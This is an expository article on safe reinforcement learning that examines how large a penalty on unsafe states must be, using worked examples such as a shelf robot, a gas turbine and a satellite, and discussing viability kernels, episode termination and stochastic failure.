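# Safe reinforcement learning by penalising unsafe states, and the assumption that safety is known and does not change

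## The method and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The designer writes a rule that gives a number, the reward, after every action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward, or return. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that can do damage while they learn or afterwards, such as a robot that can break itself or a car that can hit a pedestrian. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as maximising expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters during training, deployment or both.

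In the simplest safe reinforcement learning method, the designer decides which states the agent must never enter, subtracts a large number from the reward whenever it enters one, and trains it as usual. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, argued that earlier work of this kind assumed that safety is known in advance and does not change. How far they were right depends on what the method requires of the designer, which a very small example can show.

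### A robot on a shelf

A warehouse shelf has five cells in a row. A robot is on cell 4 with a parcel, and its task is to get the parcel to the floor. Cell 1 has a lift down to the floor. If the robot drives past cell 5, it falls off the shelf.

The *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough that the past adds nothing to it. Here it is either the robot's cell or the floor, and if it is the floor, the state also records whether the robot rode down or fell. The *actions* are moving left, moving right and, on cell 1, taking the lift. A *transition* is a move from one state to the next. Transitions are generally random, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. On this shelf, every action has one certain outcome. The *reward* is 10 when the parcel reaches the floor and 0 otherwise. States, actions, transition probabilities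 and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole run, and that figure is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each step the reward lies in the future. Because the return usually depends partly on chance, training aims to maximise the expected return.

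A robot that uses the lift moves left three times and then rides down, so it receives the reward of 10 on its fourth action. With γ = 0.9, its return is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. A robot that turns right reaches cell 5 and drives over the edge on its second action, for a return of 10 × 0.9 = 9. Both routes get the parcel to the floor, and the reward does not depend on the robot's condition, so the best policy is to drive over the edge.

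The designer now names a *failure set* F, the states the agent should never enter. Here F contains one state, "on the floor after a fall". The *penalty* p comes off the reward on entry:

new reward = r(s, a, s′) − p if s′ is in F, and r(s, a, s′) otherwise.

With p = 5, the jump returns 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5, which is less than 7.29, so the best policy is to take the lift. With p = 1, the jump returns 8.1, which is more than 7.29, so the robot still jumps.

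The rest of the training stays the same, which explains much of the method's appeal. The agent maximises its original expected return minus p times the expected discounted number of entries into F. If a failure ends the run, there can be only one entry, so this number is the probability of failure, with later failures counting for less. The penalty for each entry is p, measured in units of reward. The learning algorithm receives one number per step, with no separate signal for safety. In many papers, "cost" means this penalty. Strictly, a cost is a measure of harm that the designer records separately from the reward, and it becomes a penalty only when it is subtracted from the reward.

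### The claim of 2018 and the works behind it

Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, then at IBM Research, had planetary rovers in mind. A Mars rover discovers many hazards as it travels, and near the Moon's poles the light, on which both power and visibility depend, changes drastically over time. In the earlier literature, by contrast, they wrote that safety "was assumed to be guaranteed by assigning unsafe states a high cost". They treated this as equivalent to assuming that safety is known in advance and does not change over time. Their reasoning is presumably that assigning a cost to an unsafe state requires knowing that it is unsafe, and that fixing the cost permanently assumes the state stays unsafe. As support, they cite three works on decision-making under safety constraints and two on safe reinforcement learning, one of which is the survey by García and Fernández.

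That survey describes a much more varied field, which García and Fernández sort into two families of methods. In one, researchers change what the agent optimises. They may judge a policy by its worst case, which favours a policy that always returns 310 + 2γ over one that has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ. They may also subtract a measure of risk from the expected return, maximise the return within fixed bounds on some other quantity, or borrow a risk measure from finance. In the other family, researchers keep the objective and change how the agent explores. The agent may start with prior knowledge of the task, derive its policy from demonstrations, take advice from a teacher, or use an estimate of risk to guide which actions it tries.

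Penalising error states belongs to the risk-sensitive part of the first family. The method comes from Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), one of three works under one of the survey's twelve lowest-level headings. In the survey's formulation, the agent maximises expected return minus β times the discounted probability of ending in an error state. This is the shelf robot's objective with β in place of p, apart from a constant factor of γ that depends on when the penalty is applied.

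The survey gives a reason to prefer this measure of risk to the variance of return or the worst-case return. In a grid world of Geibel and Wysotzki, the agent slips in a wrong direction with probability 0.21, earns 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else, and ends its run on entering an error state. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance of return than one that heads for the goals, and the worst case is the same for all policies, so neither measure identifies the dangerous policy. García and Fernández still criticise the method, because the agent has to visit error states repeatedly before it can avoid them, and because an action's value no longer shows its true long-term worth once risk is mixed into it.

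García and Fernández also do not treat safety as known and fixed throughout the survey. Some of the work they cover fits the 2018 description. Geramifard and colleagues, for instance, assume a function that identifies which states the agent is allowed to be in, and the survey lists the difficulty of modelling that function correctly as a drawback. But García and Fernández also point out that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable. In discussing worst-case methods, they warn that a learned model of the environment may be wrong, or that the environment's behaviour may change while a policy is running. One answer they describe is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable model in a set of candidates. The 2018 sentence describes part of the literature, but it is a poor summary of the survey it cites.

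It fits the other reinforcement-learning source no better. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) worked on gas turbines, where a high output can set off a humming in the combustion chamber that damages the machine. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a fixed threshold, so low reward marks the danger, as in the classical method. But they say that a function rating the safety of an action "can hardly be specified in advance", and they have the agent learn one from the data it collects. They also note that an optimal policy is not necessarily safe, so they train a separate backup policy to maximise the lowest future reward, and the agent switches to it in unfamiliar states.

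Their simulated turbine shows why checking the current reward against a threshold is not enough to keep a controller safe. The turbine's state has a fuel level between 0 and 1 and a humming level, and the fatal threshold is a reward of −1. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 2, the reward is excellent, at about 3.1, but the turbine can no longer be saved. The humming at each step is twice the fuel level times the previous humming level, and the controller can lower the fuel by only 0.05 per step. If it lowers the fuel at every step, their equations give rewards of about 2.5, 1.4, −0.3 and −3.1, and every other sequence of actions also crosses the fatal threshold.

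### Two senses of "known"

The phrase "a priori known" can mean two things, and the turbine example shows the difference. The designer may be able to recognise an unsafe state once the agent is in it, or the agent may be able to identify the state before entering it. Hans and colleagues could recognise unsafe states from the start, because they only had to check whether the reward was below −1, but their agent had to learn to identify those states in advance.

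To apply a penalty, the training program only has to recognise an unsafe state once the agent has reached it. In the formula above, the program checks whether s′ is in F after the transition. For the shelf robot, a sensor that registers a hard landing is enough, and nobody needs to know how long the shelf is or where the robot is standing. Similarly, when a driving simulator reports a collision, the program subtracts the penalty, though no one has listed all the situations that end in a collision.

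This has limited use. An agent that starts with only a landing sensor finds the edge by falling off it, which does little harm in a simulator but ends the mission on the Moon. For the agent to be safe from the first step, it or its designer has to identify enough safe states before it enters them. A planner that computes a whole route before moving needs the unsafe states specified in advance. The inference of Wachi and colleagues therefore holds for guaranteed safety during learning, but not for penalties in general.

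Their own method replaces advance knowledge with the weaker assumption that similar states have similar levels of safety at similar times, so measurements in safe places can be used to predict unsafe ones nearby. They exclude binary hazards, such as cliffs and rocks, and hazards that appear suddenly between one step and the next. The end of a shelf is a binary hazard, so a robot in cell 4 gets no warning that cell 5 is the last one unless it has a sensor that looks ahead.

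### Three things that can change

"Time-invariant" needs the same treatment, because a penalised problem has three separate parts that can go out of date.

*Which states are unsafe* may change. Suppose that technicians work in the lift shaft from two o'clock to four every afternoon, and a robot at the lift would injure them. Cell 1 then belongs in F during those hours, and a reward that leaves it out fails to penalise an unsafe state. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar study this kind of change. In their formal problem, the safety value of a state depends on the time, but the rule for moving from state to state and the threshold that the safety value has to reach are fixed.

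The *dynamics* may change instead. Suppose the robot's wheels wear smooth, so that moving right from cell 4 now sometimes carries it over the edge. The failure set hasn't changed and the penalty is still correct, but the trained policy is out of date because it is based on the old transitions. The survey's warning about models that change while a policy is being executed concerns this case.

The *tolerated level of risk* may also change. If the warehouse opens a walkway for visitors under the shelf, the robot will fall as often as before, and for the same reasons, but the owner will accept far fewer falls, so p will be too low. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a related case, a formulation with a separate safety threshold for every time step, and gives the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive. A drop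 in the limit from 50 to 30 can be described either as a change in the threshold or as the addition of driving at 40 to the unsafe states. García and Fernández mention a similar ambiguity when a human teacher changes his or her mind about what is risky while the agent is still learning.

The 2018 description does fit Hans and colleagues on this point, because their threshold stays at −1 and the equations for their turbine do not change.

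### Where penalties stand now

The plain penalty has become less popular among theorists. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025, revised April 2026), Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues call the constrained Markov decision process the prevalent formalism, in which the agent maximises return while keeping expected cost under a stated limit. They treat a fixed weighted sum of reward and cost as an alternative that requires tuning and does not guarantee that the limit holds. But they write that a penalty can still encode a rule that must hold at every step, if each violation sends the agent to a failure state it can never leave and incurs a heavy penalty.

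In applied work, by contrast, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most common reward terms in studies that use the driving simulator CARLA. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives the agent a large negative reward for colliding with a vehicle, pedestrian or obstacle. However, the paper reports that the agent also learned to drive safely with this penalty set to zero, because another part of the reward already steered it away from risky situations. So even when a reward function includes a penalty, something else may be keeping the agent safe.

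Researchers also use fixed penalties as baselines for newer methods. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes two, identical except that one subtracts 1 and the other 1,000 when the system leaves the safe set. Penalties in driving research also vary widely. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets the penalty at 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, against a reward of 25 for reaching the destination. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a penalty such as 3,000 for a collision.

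## Choosing the unsafe states and the size of the penalty

For the shelf robot, a designer can calculate how large the penalty p has to be. From cell 4, taking the lift is best if p exceeds 1.9. From cell 5, the lift is one move further away and returns only 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56, while the jump takes a single action and returns 10 − p, so p has to exceed 3.44. A penalty of 3 is therefore large enough for a robot that starts on cell 4, but if someone puts the robot down on cell 5, its best policy is to drive over the edge.

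So the penalty has to be large enough for every state from which the agent can still stay safe, not only for its usual starting point. In larger problems nobody can compare every route, but researchers have proved general bounds on how large a penalty is enough. The main proofs assume that every action has one certain outcome, as in the shelf example.

### Unsafe states that are not failures

Listing only failures as unsafe leaves out the states from which failure is certain but has not yet happened. The gas turbine simulated by Hans and colleagues could be in such a state while its reward was still excellent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit the pedestrian in front of it but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time.

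Suppose the car can change its speed by one cell per second at the start of each second, and then moves at the new speed for that second. From a speed of 4, full braking takes it 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells further before it stops. If the pedestrian is 7 cells ahead, the car stops just short. If he is 6 cells ahead, the car hits him in the third second even under full braking, and no other way of driving delays the collision more. Nobody is hurt yet when the distance is 6 cells, so the state is not in the failure set, but entering it is already a mistake because the collision can no longer be avoided.

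The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A state outside it is either a failure or leads to one whatever the agent does, so no method can do better than to keep the agent inside the kernel. For states outside the kernel, the important quantity is the *maximum time to failure*, which is the longest the agent can delay the failure. For a car with a top speed of 4, it is three seconds.

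Thomas and colleagues ask the designer to specify only the failure set, because finding the edge of the kernel, beyond which failure is unavoidable, would require knowing how the system moves. The learning algorithm can find the other unsafe states, since the value of a state, meaning the best return the agent can get from it, already includes any failure that lies ahead. But the discount factor shrinks the penalty for a distant failure, so the penalty must be large enough to still outweigh everything the agent might gain before failing.

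Some recent work uses a kernel with a time limit. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a state lies outside the kernel if failure within a fixed number of steps is unavoidable with high probability. This definition makes the kernel easier to estimate from short predictions but ignores failures that come later.

### A bound from the range of the rewards

Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty from only four quantities: the smallest and largest possible rewards, r_min and r_max, the discount factor γ, and a number of steps H within which any unsafe action leads to failure. Here, an action is unsafe if it takes the agent out of the viability kernel. After failing, the agent stays in the failed state forever and receives the penalty C at every step.

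After an unsafe action, the best the agent can hope for is to collect r_max for H steps before it starts to pay C:

r_max(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) − C(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …) = [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay in the kernel for ever, and in the worst case it collects r_min at every step, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). Every safe action is better than every unsafe one if the best return after an unsafe action is still below the worst return after a safe one. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

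C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, this becomes C > 1/γ^H − 1. The agent receives the penalty C at every step after failure, so the total penalty is larger than C suggests. A single penalty of C/(1 − γ) on the first step after failure has the same effect and is easier to compare with the penalties in other work.

| Discount factor γ | Steps to failure H | C, paid at every step | Equivalent single penalty |
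|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | 376,000 |

In the top row, the agent can collect at most ten rewards of 1 before it fails, so a single penalty slightly above 10 outweighs them. In the bottom row, the agent can gain no more than 10 in discounted reward, however long it postpones failure. The penalty there is still enormous because discounting multiplies it by 0.9^100, or about 0.000027, when the agent decides whether to take the unsafe action.

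The paper's assumptions match this derivation except in where the steps to failure are counted from. In the formal assumption they are counted from the state that the unsafe action leads to, but in the proof they are counted from the unsafe action itself, one step earlier. In the car example, suppose the pedestrian is 10 cells ahead and the speed is 4, so braking is still safe. Keeping the speed at 4 leaves 6 cells, and the collision follows three seconds later. The assumption therefore holds with a horizon of H = 3, although the failure comes four steps after the unsafe action. Suppose also that γ = 0.9 and that the reward is 1 for every step on the unsafe route and 0 on the safe route. With H = 3, the formula requires C to be above 0.37, but at C = 0.4 the unsafe route still has a return of about 0.8, against 0 for the safe one. With H = 4, C must be above 0.52, which is enough to make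 the safe route better. A designer who estimates the time to failure from the state after the mistake should therefore add one step.

This slip does not affect the argument, which is deliberately pessimistic. It compares the highest possible return with a failure to the lowest possible return without one, and in most tasks neither occurs. Because the argument assumes these extremes, the designer needs no model of the system beyond H. The paper's training algorithm even estimates r_min and r_max from the rewards seen so far, and recomputes C as they change.

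### A finite threshold

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, ask whether a penalty can make the policy safe without distorting the designer's task. This requires the solution to the penalised problem to be the ideal policy, the one with the highest return among all policies that never fail.

Their Theorem 2 applies when the time to failure outside the kernel has an upper limit T. It states that there is then a finite threshold p*, and that for every penalty above p*, every optimal policy of the penalised problem stays in the kernel and earns the highest return any safe policy can earn. The designer therefore does not need to know p* exactly, because any larger penalty gives the same result.

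The proof first compares a policy that leaves the kernel with one that copies it until just before it leaves and then switches to safe behaviour. Both receive the same reward up to the switch. If the best value outside the kernel is lower than the worst value inside it, the second policy receives more from then on, so a policy that leaves the kernel cannot be optimal. In discrete time, the comparison also includes the reward for the step that crosses the boundary.

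A large enough penalty can create this gap. Outside the kernel, the agent fails within time T, so discounting can shrink the penalty only by a limited factor. Raising p therefore lowers all the values outside the kernel as far as the designer likes. Inside the kernel, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the values cannot fall below the return of the best safe policy. In theory, a very large penalty also does no harm, because once the best policy never fails, the penalty no longer affects the choice between safe policies.

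For systems in continuous time, the threshold is

p* = (Rτ − V_min) e^(T/τ) − Rτ,

where R is the highest reward per unit of time outside the kernel and V_min is the lowest value that the best safe policy has in any state of the kernel. The quantity τ is the agent's time horizon. A reward that lies τ in the future counts for about 37 per cent of its size, and in discrete steps γ = e^(−1/τ). A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, and 0.9 gives about 9.5 steps.

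So the threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the time horizon. In the bottom row of the table, the agent fails ten and a half horizons after its mistake. The bound from Thomas and colleagues contains the same factor, since 1/γ^H equals e^(H/τ). The two bounds are also close in size. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and failure ten steps after the unsafe action, the discrete version of the theorem gives a single penalty of 11.6, and Thomas and colleagues give 10.6. The first is larger because Massiani and colleagues count one more reward, in the failed state itself. In other problems their formula can give a much smaller penalty, because V_min depends on what the best safe policy earns rather than on receiving r_min for ever.

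### A robot that takes time to fall

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the theorem with another robot on a shelf, but this one spends some time in the air when it falls. The shelf has length L = 1 and the robot drives at speed v = 0.2, so it needs 5 units of time to cross from the open edge to the far end. Its reward is −1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it can stay with a reward of 0. It receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, and a penalty of p when it hits the ground and breaks. The reward is badly designed on purpose, since it encourages the robot to fall.

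The hardest decision is at the edge. With τ = 1, driving to the far end costs 1 − e^(−5) = 0.993 in discounted reward. A fall that lasts 1 unit of time earns 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632, after which the robot pays a penalty that counts for 0.368p. Staying on the shelf is better if

0.632 − 0.368p < −0.993,

so p has to exceed about 4.4. Now suppose that the shelf is higher and the fall lasts 5 units of time. The fall earns 0.993, only slightly more than before, but the penalty now counts for 0.0067p, and p has to exceed about 295. Falling has hardly become more attractive. The penalty just comes too late to count for much.

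A longer time horizon lowers the threshold at first, because the agent counts more of the penalty. For the fall of 1 unit, the formula gives a threshold of 59 for τ = 0.2 and 4.2 for τ = 1.5. Beyond that the threshold rises again, towards 6, because an agent with a very long horizon counts the whole penalty but also the full loss of 5 from crossing the shelf and the full gain of 1 from the fall. Massiani and colleagues point out that a long horizon can encourage failure in this way when safe states have negative rewards, so increasing γ does not always make up for a penalty that is too small.

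The exponential growth comes from discounting. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks without discounting, in which the agent has to reach some end state, safe or unsafe. If the outcome of every action is certain, the paper's sufficient penalty is the range of the rewards times the largest number of steps the agent can take before it reaches an end state, so the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the task.

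They also claim that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour whatever the task's rewards, but this is true only for the least favourable rewards in the range. In their example, the safe route takes two steps with a reward of -1 each, and the formula correctly gives a penalty of 2. If reaching the goal gave a reward of 5 instead, the rewards would span a range of 6 and the formula would give a penalty of 12. But the safe route would then return 4, so a penalty of 1 would be enough.

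### Rewards that make failure attractive

The designer controls two quantities in the formula for p* through the ordinary reward, and a simulated satellite shows how much they matter. The satellite's state is its distance from the planet and its speed towards or away from the planet. A weak thruster can push it in either direction. The satellite fails if it crashes, at a distance of 1, or goes out of radio range, at a distance of 15. Its task is to settle at a distance of 10. Massiani and colleagues divided the states into a 401 by 301 grid, let the controller choose a new thrust every second, set γ = 0.6 and computed the values exactly.

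The first reward was 1 for being at rest at distance 10 and 0 everywhere else. With this reward, any positive penalty is enough, because a satellite that starts outside the kernel cannot come to rest at distance 10 and so earns no reward.

Designers seldom use such a sparse reward, because an agent that learns by trial and error may take very long to find the one rewarded state. They reward partial progress instead, which is called reward shaping. Massiani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 whenever the satellite is within 1 of the right distance, whatever its speed. A satellite that moves through this zone too fast to stop still collects the reward before it fails. With this reward, the penalty had to be 111. When γ = 0.6, a penalty nine seconds away counts for about 1 per cent of its size, so a penalty of 111 at that delay offsets an immediate reward of only about 1.

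The next reward penalised motion. The satellite lost 1 whenever its speed was 2 or more, and also lost the square of its thrust, which is at most 1. No state gives a positive reward, but some safe states have low values because the satellite has to brake for a while before it can rest. Until the penalty for unsafe states reached 136, some states in the kernel had lower values than some states outside it.

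Positive rewards outside the kernel and negative rewards inside it therefore raise the necessary penalty. Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it do not raise it, and can lower it. If a task uses only these last two kinds of reward, any positive penalty is enough.

The designer usually doesn't know the kernel exactly, but can often recognise a suspicious reward. Rewarding the satellite only when it is both near the target and slow removes most of the reward for doomed states. The shelf robot's reward had the same defect, because the robot earned 10 for delivering the parcel even if it broke in the process. If the owner rewards only deliveries by lift, jumping earns nothing and even a robot on cell 5 should turn round.

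Applying the penalty early also allows it to be smaller. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier of two unsafe states when one leads to the other. On the high shelf, with everything else unchanged, a penalty applied as the robot crosses the edge needs to be about 2, whereas one applied when it reaches the ground has to be 295. The fall still gains 0.993 and the drive still loses 0.993, but the discount no longer shrinks the penalty.

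Penalising the agent at the edge of the kernel requires more knowledge, because the program has to detect when the robot can no longer save itself. If the penalty starts too early, it also applies to states inside the kernel, and the agent may avoid safe routes. For the car, the designer could penalise any distance shorter than the braking distance at the current speed. That distance is exact on a dry road if the designer knows how well the brakes work. Otherwise it is an estimate that may be too short or too long.

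### Ending the episode

Training usually proceeds in episodes, which end after a fixed time or when something goes wrong. Many simulators end the episode as soon as the robot falls. According to *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), this typically speeds up training greatly, but it can also give the agent an incentive to fail. The agent receives no reward or penalty after an episode ends, so if it would otherwise lose reward at every step, it does better by ending the episode early.

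Nangue Tasse and colleagues show the effect in a task with four states. From the start state, one action leads directly to an unsafe end state, and the other leads to the goal through an intermediate state. Each step gives a reward of −1. With no further penalty, the total reward is −1 for the unsafe route and −2 for the safe one, so the optimal policy takes the unsafe route. The safe route becomes optimal only when the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

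The effect is much larger in a long task. An agent that loses 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.99, has a return of −100. If it fails on its next action, it loses 1 for that step and receives the penalty, so any penalty below 99 makes immediate failure the optimal policy. A designer who thinks of the reward of −1 as a mild incentive to hurry might consider a penalty of 50 for a crash severe, but it would lead the agent to crash at once.

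Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, because every policy gains or loses the same amount, but it matters when failure ends the episode. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the bound of Thomas and colleagues requires a single penalty of 10.6 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, raises the required penalty to 110.6, even though the differences between rewards stay the same.

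The problem is well known in imitation learning, where a program learns a reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a common reward that is always negative because it is the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1. An agent tends to end the episode quickly under such a reward, which the paper calls "termination bias". Always-positive rewards can instead lead an agent to prolong the episode without finishing the task.

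*DERAIL* (2020) includes two very small tasks that reveal either bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for each step is 1 in one task and -1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias does well on one task and badly on the other. The bias often comes from a programming choice, since many implementations wrongly give the final state a value of zero.

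The two usual remedies are a penalty for ending early and an *alive bonus*, a constant reward for every step on which the agent has not failed. The bonus works because it removes the negative rewards inside the kernel. But it also mixes an incentive for safety into the ordinary reward, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues therefore removed it from three simulated walking tasks, so that their agents would not learn to stay upright merely because the bonus rewarded it.

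*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) addresses a newer form of the problem. In its training method, breaking a constraint raises a termination probability, which scales down the agent's reward. Designers of walking robots commonly subtract small amounts from the reward for power consumption and jerky movement. If the reward contains such terms, breaking a constraint scales down these deductions along with the reward for the task, which partly offsets the punishment. The paper solves this by making every term non-negative. Instead of subtracting the power ψ, it adds exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. This term is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as the power rises. The robot still gets more reward for using less power, but it can no longer reduce a deduction by breaking a constraint.

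### Why not choose a huge penalty

By the theorem, every penalty above the threshold gives the same optimal policy, but the size of the penalty can still affect how well an algorithm learns that policy. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble when a program only approximates the values, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. *CSPO* (2026) adds that in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent policies, large penalty weights increase the random variation in the training signal and can make the agent overly cautious.

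Nangue Tasse and colleagues observed the trade-off in a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, using penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones to longer training. The designer usually cannot compute the threshold, since it depends on values that the agent has yet to learn. Their algorithm therefore estimates the penalty during training. It tracks the highest and lowest values it has seen and uses the difference between them as the penalty whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. The designer no longer has to choose a number, but the penalty starts at zero, so the agent has to fail before it learns anything from it.

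In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the penalised agents for one task, flying a quadrotor, start with a policy that can already follow a path, because otherwise they would explore poorly at first. This makes the comparison fairer to the penalty method, but it also means that the agents did not have to learn to fly from the penalty alone.

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Some designers penalise larger violations more, which gives the learning algorithm a smoother signal but can leave small violations worthwhile at any finite weight. Suppose a driver gains a reward of 1 for each kilometre per hour above the limit and receives a penalty of ρx² for exceeding it by x. The driver's best choice is x = 1/(2ρ), which is 0.5 km/h when ρ = 1 and 0.005 km/h when ρ = 100. No finite ρ brings it to zero, because the penalty for a small enough excess is always less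 than the reward. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties like this one typically require an infinite weight to match the original constraint exactly. A finite weight can be enough only for certain penalties with a sharp corner or a jump at the limit. The fixed penalty that Massiani and colleagues apply on failure has such a jump, because even the smallest entry into the failure set incurs the full amount.

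### Where the proofs stop

The two penalty bounds for discounted tasks require the designer to know the failure set. A state that the designer forgets to include carries no penalty, however large p is. The bounds also apply only when the tolerated risk is exactly zero. Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample in which the designer accepts a small but non-zero probability of failure, and no fixed penalty makes all optimal policies acceptable.

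The limit on the time to failure is a more restrictive assumption than it looks. Engineers usually describe machines by smooth equations, in which nearby states change at similar rates. For example, a weak motor that keeps a pole upright can recover only up to a certain angle. Just past that angle, gravity is barely stronger than the motor, so the pole tips very slowly at first. The closer the pole starts to that angle, the longer it takes to fall, with no upper limit. The factor e^(T/τ) then has no limit either, so the proof no longer gives a finite threshold.

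Massiani and colleagues answer that smooth models are wrong about these borderline cases. A standard model of walking contains states in which a robot would take infinitely many steps to fall. In numerical studies of this and similar models, however, a walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. They also cite a study of honeybees, whose landing curve would in theory take infinitely long to reach the surface. Bees land because they stretch out their legs and touch the surface before the curve ends. This argument about modelling is plausible for machines that fall over, but it does not prove that T is finite. The satellite satisfied the assumption only because the researchers had divided its states into a finite grid.

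Policies often choose their actions partly at random, even when the outcome of each action is certain. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm, rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, and weights this reward by a setting called the *temperature*, α. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to such policies. Under the optimal policy, an action whose value is Δ lower than another's is e^(−Δ/α) times as likely to be chosen. An unsafe action therefore always has some chance of being chosen, so no finite penalty makes the policy completely safe.

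They prove instead the weaker result that, for any probability above zero, a finite penalty brings the probability of every unsafe action in the kernel below that probability. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is also safe, which matters because engineers often deploy only the most likely action after training. But the penalty has to grow with the temperature α. To make an unsafe action a thousand times less likely than a safe one, its value has to be lower by 6.9 at α = 1 and by 69 at α = 10. In a small grid world with a cliff, a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty.

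Massiani and colleagues also tested neural-network policies trained with this algorithm. In one task, the agent received more reward the closer it held a pendulum to 40 degrees from upright, and a penalty of 90 if the pendulum reached 90 degrees. The motor was too weak to recover from the 40-degree target. The trained policies leaned towards the target but stayed within the kernel. Those trained at higher temperatures kept further from its edge, which helped when the researchers added disturbances absent from training. With random disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum, choosing the most likely actions avoided failure in 16 per cent of episodes after training at a temperature of 0.1, and in practically all of them after training at 0.5.

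The caution had a drawback in a hopping robot, where some policies trained at high temperatures stood still and collected the alive bonus. Ending the episode on failure had the opposite effect from the one it has in tasks that penalise every step. The agent earns a reward for varied choices at every step, so ending the episode early takes away the remaining rewards and acts as an additional penalty.

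These experiments are encouraging, but they do not extend the proof to neural networks. In the original theorem, a penalty can lower the values outside the kernel without changing those inside it. A network computes all its values with the same parameters, so adjusting the value of one state also changes the values of others. The 2021 paper left open whether any finite penalty is enough with a network.

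*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) suggests combining the penalised policy with a planner that checks the constraints explicitly. The paper analyses a more general form of penalty, under which the optimal policy may still violate a constraint. But if the penalty is large enough and some policy satisfies the constraints, then close to each action of the optimal policy there are others that satisfy the constraints strictly and still make progress on the task. The planner can search for these actions, starting from the learned policy. The analysis covers only the exact optimal policy, and a trained network may differ from it by more than the planner can correct.

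## What a penalty does when failure can happen by chance

The proofs that a penalty is sufficient assume that every action has one certain outcome. In practice, wheels slip and sensors give wrong readings, so an action often has only some probability of failure.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a warehouse at normal speed or at high speed. Driving fast adds 0.5 to its return per trip, because the parcel arrives earlier, but raises the probability of a crash by 1 in 10,000. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000, the extra risk lowers the expected return by 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. This is less than 0.5, so the optimal policy is to drive fast. Even if training works correctly, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day under this policy will have one extra crash a day on average.

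Leaving discounting aside, an agent that maximises expected return takes the riskier of two actions whenever

extra return > penalty × added probability of failure.

The penalty therefore sets how much extra reward the agent needs before it will accept a given risk. With a penalty of 1,000, any gain above 0.1 is enough for it to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure. The robot in the example slows down only if the penalty is above 5,000, and if driving fast added a risk of only 1 in a million, the penalty would have to be above 500,000. The trade-off is the same at every level of risk, so the agent needs the same gain to go from no risk to 1 in 10,000 as to go from 50 per cent to 50.01 per cent.

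The owner may want this if money can repair the damage. If a crash costs 20,000 euros and a reward of 1 stands for 5 euros of profit, a penalty of 4,000 makes the robot take exactly the risks that yield the highest average profit. The robot still drives fast, because doing so gains 2.50 euros per trip and causes 2 euros of expected damage. Few people would accept the same calculation if the robot might run into a child.

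### Three aims

A designer may want no failures at all, the lowest probability of failure any policy can achieve, or a probability below some acceptable level. When outcomes are deterministic and a safe policy exists, one large penalty can achieve all three goals. When outcomes depend on chance, a policy can meet one of these goals without meeting the others.

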